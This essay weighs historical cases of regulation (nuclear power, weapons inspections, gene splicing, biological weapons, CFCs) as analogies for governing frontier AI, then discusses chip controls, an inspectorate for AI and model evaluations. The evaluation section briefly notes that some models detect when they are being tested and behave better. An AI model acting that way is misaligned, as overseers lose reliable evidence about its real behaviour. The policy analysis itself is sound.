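Nuclear power is the strongest example of how precaution can cause more deaths than it prevents. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than reactors do, so if safety rules made reactors too expensive and utilities burned coal instead, the rules may have led to deaths.

Early reactors got cheaper with experience. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) covers seven countries that built 58% of the world's power reactors. At first, construction costs fell by 24% with each doubling of the worldwide capacity built or under construction. In the late 1960s the trend reversed in the United States, where costs rose by 94% with each further doubling. Within a few years it also reversed in the other countries that were already building reactors.

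*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks American construction costs into their parts to find out why they rose. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. Repeating a design usually didn't make it cheaper. For three of the four standard reactor designs studied, the first plant cost the least.

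They then examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the increase came from safety inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on site. Another 30% or so came from research and development, including a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The remaining 40% came from other declines in productivity. In one survey, workers were idle or unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools.

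The 30% applies only to the rise in the cost of the containment building, not of nuclear power as a whole. The building's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's total in the years to 1987, and safety rules may have affected other parts of the plant more or less. The figure also leaves out indirect effects. The new design was partly meant to improve safety, and changing rules made some workers less productive by forcing them to redo finished work. With these effects included, regulation's share of the rise in the building's cost could be anywhere from 30% to well over half.

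Experience in Asia suggests that unpredictable rules do more damage than strict ones. Lang found that South Korea, which started building reactors in 1972, cut its costs by 33% with each doubling of world capacity. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that China halved its construction costs over two decades, and they credit stable regulation, standard designs and domestic suppliers. By contrast, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) point out in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that regulators in many democracies often added requirements after construction had begun. But Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that outsiders have verified few of the Asian cost figures.

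### Deaths from burning coal instead

Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many lives existing reactors had saved. They multiplied each year's nuclear output by the deaths that the same electricity would have caused if it had come from fossil fuels, mostly coal:

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
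|---|---|
| Coal | 28.7 (range 7 to 114) |
| Natural gas | 2.8 (range 0.7 to 11) |
| Nuclear | 0.07 |

By this method, nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from 1971 to 2009 and caused about 4,900. The estimate of deaths prevented could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, but even a quarter of it is nearly 100 times the number of deaths caused. These figures cover only reactors that companies built despite the rules, so they don't measure the losses the rules caused.

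Lang tried to count the lives lost because companies did not build more reactors. In one scenario, the world kept adding 30 gigawatts of capacity a year after 1985, close to the peak rate. In the other, construction kept accelerating as it had from 1960 to 1976. Lang used a coal death rate of 60 per terawatt-hour, about twice Kharecha and Hansen's, so the last column shows the results recalculated with their rates.

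| Scenario | Nuclear capacity in 2015 | Deaths avoided (Lang) | Deaths avoided (Kharecha and Hansen's rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 383 gigawatts | – | – |
| Steady growth | 1,096 gigawatts | 4.2 million | 2.0 million |
| Accelerating growth | 2,366 gigawatts | 9.5 million | 4.6 million |

The accelerating scenario is hard to believe. It requires six times as many reactors as the world had, and Lang's cost trend would have made American ones about 95% cheaper than they were in 2015. Neither scenario includes additional deaths from accidents, though a much larger fleet under looser rules would presumably have had more. Lang did not study why construction stalled, so we can't blame regulation for the whole loss. But if regulation caused only a tenth of the shortfall in the steady scenario, it still caused about 200,000 deaths at the lower death rates, before subtracting any lives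 it saved by preventing accidents.

A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Coal plants producing the same amount would kill about 225 people. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected in 2005 that the 1986 disaster might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Makarin and colleagues put the cost of the emergency response and clean-up at $68 billion, equivalent to another 6,800 deaths at $10 million each, which brings the total to 10,800. A rule that stopped the reactor from being built would therefore be justified only if the risk of such an accident were at least about 2% a year (225 ÷ 10,800). At that rate, 400 reactors would have an average of about eight accidents on the scale of Chernobyl each year.

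The threshold is lower where the alternative is cleaner, at about 0.2% if gas replaced the reactor. Replacing an American reactor with coal also seems to cause fewer than 225 deaths a year. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council study finding that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year, whereas 225 per reactor would come to about 23,000. But three plants have had major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, a rate of 0.015% a year, which is well below any of these thresholds.

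Shutting down existing reactors can also kill people. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan closed its reactors and electricity prices rose, so some people heated their homes less. The Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary of work by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, argues that within four years the higher prices had probably killed more people than the accident. Most of the accident's toll came from the evacuation, also a precaution, which led to an estimated 1,232 deaths, compared with a projected 130 from radiation.

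### Accidents also stopped the industry

Supporters of regulation argue instead that nuclear power would have gained more from fewer accidents than from fewer rules. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no proven radiation deaths, but according to Brookings (2016), American utilities cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders afterwards. Nuclear companies set up their own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because their leaders feared that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the industry.

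The accident was only one reason for the cancellations. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. By the early 1970s, utilities were already facing weaker demand forecasts, trouble raising money and competition from coal, according to Power Magazine.

Chernobyl frightened far more people. Makarin and colleagues compared 34 countries that have had nuclear power and found that the number of working reactors almost stopped growing after 1986, with most of the slowdown in democracies. They also found that fossil fuel companies took advantage of the fear. Members of the US Congress who received more money from these companies were less likely to vote for nuclear power after the disaster, but not before it. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often.

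They estimate that the slowdown caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, but caution against taking the number literally. They probably attribute too much of the slowdown to Chernobyl. Lang's data show that construction starts peaked in 1976, so fewer new reactors would have opened in the late 1980s even without the disaster.

The containment building also helped limit the harm at Three Mile Island by keeping most of the radioactive material inside. The Chernobyl reactor had no such building. The Three Mile Island accident caused no proven deaths, yet it did great damage to the nuclear industry. An accident that killed thousands of Americans might have shut the industry down, and utilities would have burned even more coal. A rule that prevents such an accident can therefore save many more people than the accident itself would have killed.

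This doesn't justify every rule. Once construction stopped, utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such reactors are more likely to have accidents. Rules that block new designs can therefore leave people with older, more dangerous ones. The evidence supports spending heavily on containment and accident prevention, but changing the requirements halfway through construction is hard to defend.

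### How nuclear inspections work

Nuclear weapons required an international agreement because no country could protect itself from them by controlling only its own factories. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five powers commit to negotiating towards disarmament.

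An inspection resembles a bank audit. Each country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the reports with the operators' records, measure samples, put seals on containers and install cameras. They try to catch any diversion of a "significant quantity" in time. That is roughly the amount needed for one bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium. For material that could go almost straight into a weapon, the agency aims to detect a loss within about a month.

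In the early 2020s, inspecting more than 1,300 nuclear sites cost the IAEA roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget. At $10 million per death avoided, the inspections would break even by preventing fewer than 20 deaths a year, far fewer than a single nuclear explosion could cause. The low cost is one reason some people want a similar agency for AI. But the figure leaves out the time of the companies and governments being inspected, and the much larger sums that countries spend on intelligence and on the alliances that support the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

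### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

Kennedy was warning about what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the gap between 20 and nine doesn't measure the treaty's effect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea is the only country to have joined as a non-nuclear state and later built a bomb. This impressive record may overstate the treaty's effect, because countries that didn't want nuclear weapons were also the most willing to sign. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for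 this and still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb.

American alliances explain part of the restraint. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret programmes, and both depended on it too much to refuse. Alliances can't explain every case, since neutral Sweden and Switzerland also gave up their plans. The treaty and the alliances probably strengthened each other, because a country under American protection still wanted some assurance that its neighbours weren't building bombs.

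Inspections have failed in several ways:

- Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. They had authority to check only the materials and buildings that Iraq had declared, and learned the extent of the programme after the 1991 Gulf War.
- North Korea's declaration did not match the samples that inspectors took in 1992. They had caught a likely violation but couldn't make the country comply. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
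- Iran hid an enrichment plant until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. By June 2025, inspectors estimated that it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States then bombed its enrichment sites, and the inspectors lost track of the material.

After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA wrote a stronger agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and test the environment for traces of nuclear material. Most countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary, so the countries that cause the most concern can refuse it or stop applying it.

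### The gene-splicing pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Some of them worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments until they knew more. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause, although nobody had the power to enforce it.

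About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most gene-splicing work under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Experiments that looked harmless needed only ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for federally funded research, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

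The NIH also paid for tests of how dangerous the work was. In one, its scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, and the DNA was far less dangerous in bacteria than in the virus itself. The agency relaxed the guidelines substantially in 1979 and again in the early 1980s. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, since the rules were easy to change and the agency collected the evidence for changing them.

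The pause delayed most researchers by about seven months, but the guidelines slowed some of them for years. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to fly to a British military laboratory to work with the human insulin gene, and the experiment failed because its sample was contaminated. Researchers working with Genentech, a young company, had built the gene from chemicals instead, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and they produced human insulin that year. The rules thus changed who made human insulin first but apparently did little to delay the medicine, which American regulators approved in 1982.

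James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the effort a mistake because the danger had been imaginary. He was mostly right about the danger, so the precautions probably prevented little harm. But nobody knew this in 1974, and the pause was short enough to be worthwhile as a way to find out. It was also easier to arrange because most of the people who could do the experiments knew one another, depended on the same funders and had little money at stake. By 1980, when biotechnology companies were selling shares to the public, a voluntary pause would have been much harder.

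### A weapons ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons. It has no inspectors. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, and many officials doubted that biological weapons were useful enough for anyone to cheat.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit the cause until 1992.

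Germs are much harder to inspect than uranium, so although the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to show that a treaty needs inspections, it is an imperfect test. A nuclear bomb requires kilograms of rare material that comes from large, distinctive facilities. Someone can grow a biological weapon from a tiny sample with the equipment used to make vaccines, then destroy the evidence within hours. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than the IAEA normally has, and they still needed four years to get the government to admit it had produced biological weapons.

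Governments spent years negotiating an inspection scheme for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets. Supporters replied that even occasional visits would have made a programme as large as Biopreparat harder to hide. That is probably true, but visits would probably not have done the same for a small programme. The convention may still have discouraged some countries by making biological weapons shameful, but it did not discourage the Soviet Union and may have helped the Soviet programme by reassuring other countries.

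### Saving the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

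The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by only half. Scientists reviewed the evidence regularly, and governments tightened the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992, when they required rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries got an extra ten years and money from a fund that the rich countries paid into. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which removed most of the advantage of staying out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

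Replacing CFCs cost industry much less than it had predicted. In *Polluted Data* (1997), Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges report that carmakers expected air conditioners without CFCs to add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car, but the actual increase was $40 to $400. The American government forecast that a 50% cut would cost $3.55 per kilogram of CFCs. Five years later, it forecast $2.45 per kilogram for a complete and faster phase-out. Chemical companies had found substitutes sooner than expected, and some electronics firms saved money by changing how they cleaned circuit boards. Forecasts for other environmental rules have been less consistently wrong.

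Estimates of the total benefit vary a great deal, but all of them exceed the cost. A study for the Canadian government in 1997 put the worldwide cost through 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits to farming, fisheries and materials at $459 billion. It left about 333,500 avoided deaths from skin cancer out of the second sum. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein describes an official American forecast that did put a price on lives:

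| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All members cut CFCs | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

These are forecasts by the agency that wanted the rule, and they rely on preventing deaths many decades away. But even if the agency exaggerated the benefits tenfold, the benefits to the United States of acting alone would have been more than six times its costs, so it had little reason to wait for other countries or to cheat.

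The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries cut CFCs early because it was in their own interest, and would have done so without a treaty. This is the main objection to treating the Montreal Protocol as a triumph of international law. Their argument is plausible for the first cuts in rich countries, but less convincing for the complete phase-out, or for poorer countries that needed money and feared losing trade.

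The Montreal Protocol relies mainly on governments to report their own production, but scientists can check those reports by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They used instruments in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists detected the cheating without factory inspections, although finding the factories still took work on the ground.

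The phase-out had one serious side effect. The main substitutes don't harm ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too, under the same protocol.

| What governments controlled | How they checked compliance | Cost | Benefit | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: the design, construction and operation of reactors | Licences and inspectors on site | Safety staff's interruptions caused about 30% of the rise in containment costs (Eash-Gates and colleagues); up to millions of deaths from fossil fuels if rules caused the whole slowdown (Lang) | Fewer accidents, but nobody knows how many | Whether rules, accidents or weak demand stopped the industry |
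| Nuclear weapons: the spread of bombs and bomb material | IAEA audits, cameras and visits | About €150 million a year for the IAEA, plus the cost of alliances and intelligence | Nine nuclear powers instead of the 15 or 20 Kennedy feared | How much of the restraint came from alliances |
| Gene splicing: risky laboratory experiments | Scientists' own restraint, then the threat of losing federal grants | About seven months for most researchers, years for some | Time to learn that most experiments were safe | Whether the danger justified any pause |
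| Biological weapons: their development, production and storage | No inspections | Little money, but false reassurance about the Soviet Union | Possibly fewer national programmes | Whether inspections could have caught cheats |
| CFCs: production, use and trade | National reports and measurements of the air | $21 billion for the United States, $235 billion worldwide (forecasts) | Hundreds of thousands of deaths avoided, or more | Whether countries would have acted without a treaty |

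## How far the historical analogies apply to AI

People who cite reactors, medicines or seat belts in the debate over AI are arguing by analogy. The argument has three steps:

1. Regulation was worth its cost in an earlier case because of some feature of that case.
2. AI has the same feature.
3. So regulating AI will probably be worth its cost too.

A historical analogy holds only if the feature it relies on explains the earlier outcome and AI shares that feature. The Montreal Protocol, for example, succeeded partly because chemical companies found affordable replacements for CFCs. Nobody has a safer product that does everything a frontier model does, so that reason doesn't carry over to AI. The same test applies to arguments against regulation. American nuclear reactors became more expensive partly because regulators changed the requirements during construction, but a law that only makes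 developers publish a safety plan would not have that effect.

The probabilities for the first two steps multiply. Someone who is 70% sure that a feature explains the earlier success and 50% sure that AI shares it should give the analogy only a 35% chance of holding (0.7 × 0.5, if the two judgements are independent).

The choice of analogy can also settle a policy before anyone has examined it. An essay published by the Rockefeller Foundation describes the Johnson administration's 1965 debate over Vietnam as a dispute about which earlier crisis the war resembled. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI and the policies each one suggests. Lawmakers who see AI as a product turn to product safety rules, which miss dangers that arise during development. Those who compare it to a nuclear weapon think about arms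 races, and those who compare it to electricity think about who will share the gains. Maas warns that several analogies are always available and that any of them may miss an important trait, but he doesn't want people to give them up.

*Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) is more sceptical because it treats modern AI as a fundamentally new concept. That is a good reason to distrust claims that AI is just like an earlier technology. But an argument from analogy only needs AI to share the feature that made control of the earlier technology work.

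### Seven features that affect control

| Feature | Earlier technologies | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Inspectors can count uranium, but anyone can grow germs from a tiny sample | Training needs thousands of scarce chips, while running a finished model needs far fewer |
| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy an airliner cheaply | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
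| Measurable harm | Governments count crashes and measure CFCs in the air | People can count break-ins and deepfakes, but no catastrophe has happened |
| Speed of change | Airliner designs stay in service for decades | Leading companies release new models every few months |
| Number of developers | A few large companies made most CFCs, but thousands of laboratories can grow germs | A few companies lead, and many others follow |
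| Substitutes | Industry replaced CFCs cheaply, but utilities often replaced reactors with coal | Older models can do some of the work |
| Value in ordinary use | Civilians have no use for a bomb, but they rely on cars and medicines | Very high, and spread across the economy |

AI doesn't match any earlier technology on every row. Before a company releases a model's weights or a thief steals them, the model is somewhat like enriched uranium, because it sits in a few large buildings owned by known companies. Afterwards it is more like a germ, because it can be copied and spread. Controls on training and security therefore have better precedents than attempts to recall a model people have already downloaded.

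Strict control of a technology is more expensive when the technology has high value in ordinary use, but it is still possible. Aircraft and medicines are very valuable, and governments approve both before sale. High value in ordinary use does rule out an outright ban, the simplest method used against biological weapons.

### Chips and enriched uranium

About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Raising the percentage takes special equipment that only some companies can make, so governments can restrict its export and inspect the plants.

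Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that advanced chips offer similar leverage. Each sensitive, export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. The best AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could exempt phones and ordinary computers.

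Governments could track the chips too. One method sends a coded request to a chip and times the response. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away.

The supply of AI chips is therefore easier to control than the supply of uranium. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that loses access to new ones soon falls behind, whereas stockpiled uranium remains useful.

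The nuclear comparison is much weaker when it comes to how much material a dangerous project needs. A bomb of a given design needs as much uranium today as it did in 1970. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, the requirement will fall by a factor of about 64 in four years.

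Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. Training the model in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. Four years later, training a model with the same capability would take about 450, which would fit in a small data centre. A regulator who kept the threshold at 10^26 would miss the second project. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the largest models, which would put it even further above the computation such a project needs.

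Inspectors can measure whether uranium is close to weapons grade, but they can't tell from a chip whether it is training a customer service model or one that can attack a power grid. Katzke and Futerman (2024) say in *The Manhattan Trap* that verification has worked in the past when a military technology was easy to distinguish from civilian ones and was not built into the economy. They think a government project to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would meet both conditions. That may be true of a secret military project, but today's frontier models meet neither condition, because companies train them to sell widely.

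In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the nuclear comparison altogether. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like uranium and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. The first claim seems too strong for the largest training runs, because few companies can make the chips. But they are right that chip controls can't keep a capability rare for long. Chip controls can still help governments see who is building the most advanced models and can delay the spread of a capability for some time, so their value depends on what people do during the delay.

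### An international inspectorate for AI

In 2023 several companies, academics and world leaders, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield proposes a detailed design for such an agency, which would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI, much as the nuclear agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology.

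It would grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and share their methods, and governments would then agree on standards at summits. Monitoring would begin with published documents and remote checks on chips, and inspectors would visit data centres only later. A companion treaty would stop members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to countries that broke the rules.

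Belfield answers three criticisms:

- Critics say governments don't agree about the danger, as they did about nuclear weapons. He replies that the main powers already see frontier AI as a security problem, and that tests will supply the missing evidence.
- Critics say inspectors can't examine software. He replies that they can examine training, which needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity.
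- Critics say the nuclear agency failed. He replies that most assessments judge it a success.

His second reply is persuasive as long as training needs huge data centres, and he accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if that changed. Later events have weakened his first reply. Summits were supposed to produce the standards, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

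The nuclear agency's success also took a long time. It was founded in 1957 and adopted its model agreement for inspections about 13 years later. In Gan's economic model, growing computing power makes a pause between two countries impossible to sustain after about 19 months, so an AI agency that developed at the nuclear agency's pace would be ready far too late.

Another problem is that the agency might not include China. Belfield thinks it would more likely consist of American allies, because of hostility between the United States and China and fears of espionage. The Soviet Union, by contrast, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the start. An agency without China could still save companies from repeating the same tests in a dozen countries. But it couldn't reassure Americans that China was slowing down, which is the main reason people want international inspections.

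### Model evaluations and drug trials

A licence for frontier models would depend on evaluations, as approval of a medicine depends on trials. In both cases, the company knows more about its product than the regulator does and earns money only if the product passes. Both processes can also proceed in stages. A drug company gives a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds, then thousands, and an AI company can release a model to a small group before releasing it to the public.

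A drug trial tests a fixed chemical at a set dose for a particular disease. Researchers decide in advance which outcome to measure and randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of a set dose or a target disease. Its developer can update it after the test, and customers can connect it to tools that the testers never tried.

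If researchers give a drug to 3,000 patients and none dies from it, they can be 95% confident that it kills fewer than about 1 in 1,000 (3 divided by the number tested). Evaluators who run 3,000 conversations with an AI model and get no dangerous answers can put the same limit on its rate of dangerous answers only if those conversations are a fair sample of real use. Even then, a model that holds 100 million conversations a day could give up to about 100,000 dangerous answers daily.

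Attackers make the problem worse because, unlike a disease in a drug trial, they search for weaknesses. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Some models can also tell when they are being evaluated and behave better as a result, whereas a patient's physical response to a drug doesn't depend on whether a regulator is watching. Bommasani and colleagues judge current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and note that no common standard exists for measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities. Researchers could measure this more rigorously by giving some randomly chosen novices a model and others only the internet, then comparing their work. This would be much closer to a drug trial, but it would be slow and couldn't safely include the most dangerous tasks.

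A regulator learns more from a failed evaluation than from a passed one. If a model gives correct instructions for a dangerous experiment, the regulator knows it has that ability, whereas a model may pass only because the test used the wrong questions. Drug trials are therefore a good precedent for making developers pay for tests and for stopping a release when a model fails, but a poor one for treating a pass as proof of safety.

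### The cases in the California report

The California report by Bommasani and colleagues uses six older cases to show what good AI policy might look like:

| Case | What happened | Lesson the report draws |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Designers built it for a small, trusted community, and security flaws persisted | Build in safety early, while designs can still change |
| Tobacco | Companies hid their research and lobbied for a weak warning label | Make companies disclose risks, and check what they disclose |
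| Energy | Oil companies' own models predicted global warming while they publicly stressed doubt | Let outsiders verify claims, and accept simulations as evidence |
| Pesticides | Regulators combined safety reviews and fines with emergency exemptions and practical help | Use both support and penalties |
| Building codes | Officials revised detailed standards through trial and error | Set clear standards |
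| Seat belts | The American mandate came nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt | Safety need not make a product less useful |

The tobacco and energy cases are the most relevant to AI because they depend on companies knowing things about their products that outsiders don't, which is clearly true of AI companies too. This supports disclosure and outside checks even if AI companies are more honest than tobacco companies were.

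The internet case is less convincing. Its main example is a 1988 program, written by the student Robert Morris, that copied itself onto 5–10% of internet-connected computers within a day. But the program exploited weak passwords and bugs in particular software, which people could fix without redesigning the internet. Email is a better example of a design that became hard to change, since its original version had no way to verify the sender and forged messages are still common.

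The report's argument from building codes is weaker still. People build homes every day despite strict codes, but this is little evidence that the codes are worth their cost, because a rule can make homes more expensive without stopping construction.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge some limits to their analogies. A state can enforce a building code within its borders, but AI crosses borders easily. A driver can reduce his own risk by wearing a seat belt, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. They add that AI is changing too quickly for a debate as long as the one over seat belts.

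### The internet and electricity as rival models

Opponents of strict rules draw a different lesson from the internet. Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies without official approval, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. His main example is American internet policy. A 1996 law protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, and the Clinton administration declared in 1997 that the private sector should lead. American companies went on to dominate the internet.

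Light regulation probably helped, but the United States also had a huge domestic market, strong universities, plenty of venture capital and a network its government had paid for. Thierer's analogy also requires mistakes to be small enough to correct afterwards. That was true of most websites in 1997 and is true of most uses of AI today, but people dispute whether it is true of the most capable models.

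Encryption is a better example for Thierer's side. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that every system include a way for officials to read private messages. It feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications, and some have. But court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Strict controls would have made everyone less secure to inconvenience a minority. A ban on publishing model weights could also reduce security overall if defenders need open models more than attackers do.

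Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary *AI Normal Technology* (2025). Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to reorganise the work around them. If AI spreads through the economy at a similar pace, governments have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals could get help to repair their software.

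Such measures work whether or not a terrorist uses AI, and they don't depend on controlling every developer. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that restricting AI to a few companies could also create a single point of failure, since a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it.

Critics dispute the claim that slow adoption will keep AI's dangers manageable. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can have gradual effects and still be a break from earlier ones, though it accepts that some of the policy conclusions may be right. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of the economic argument but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities make it abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan concede an important part of the critics' objection, since attackers don't have to wait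 for offices and factories to reorganise. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, which can't be determined from the history of electricity.

Resilience is also hard to carry out because it needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay admits that the American government has done little of this work. Anyone who rejects AI regulation because governments are slow and clumsy has to apply the same standard to resilience.

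The comparison with electricity does not favour leaving developers alone either. American insurers began paying for independent tests of electrical equipment in 1894, and the first national electrical code followed in 1897, when few homes had electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the trade-off between regulation and adoption false. They cite a law from 2000 that helped people trust online business by making electronic signatures valid.

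### Whether governments acted too late on social media

Supporters of regulation often answer Thierer by pointing to social media, which they say governments left alone until it had already done harm. There is some evidence of harm. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which let Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compare students who had access with students who didn't yet. Access worsened students' mental health by about 22% as much as losing a job does.

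People also value Facebook. When Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave it for four weeks, the typical participant wanted about $100. Those who left became slightly happier. It is hard to tell whether users had overestimated its value to them or would have missed it more over a longer period.

To show that governments acted too late on social media, someone would have to name a rule that lawmakers could have written at the time and that would have prevented more harm than it caused. Since 2000, American websites have needed a parent's consent to collect personal data from children under 13, but many children have lied about their age. Australia adopted a much stricter rule in December 2025, barring people under 16 from the main platforms. A similar rule in 2006 might have protected many teenagers, but nobody then knew which features would hurt them, and age checks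 were cruder.

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim. Governments could have demanded data from the platforms much earlier, which would have let researchers find the harms sooner. This is a useful precedent for AI companions, which also affect millions of users gradually, but it has little bearing on weapons or loss of control, where the worst harm might come all at once.

### Remembered disasters and forgotten fears

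Thalidomide and the ozone hole are famous because the danger was real, while most people have forgotten the warnings that came to nothing. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused a paralysing illness in roughly one in 100,000 recipients.

Forgetting false warnings can make past warnings about new technologies seem much more reliable than they were. If 10 of 100 warnings were correct, and people remember nine of those 10 but only nine of the 90 false ones, half of the warnings they remember will have been correct.

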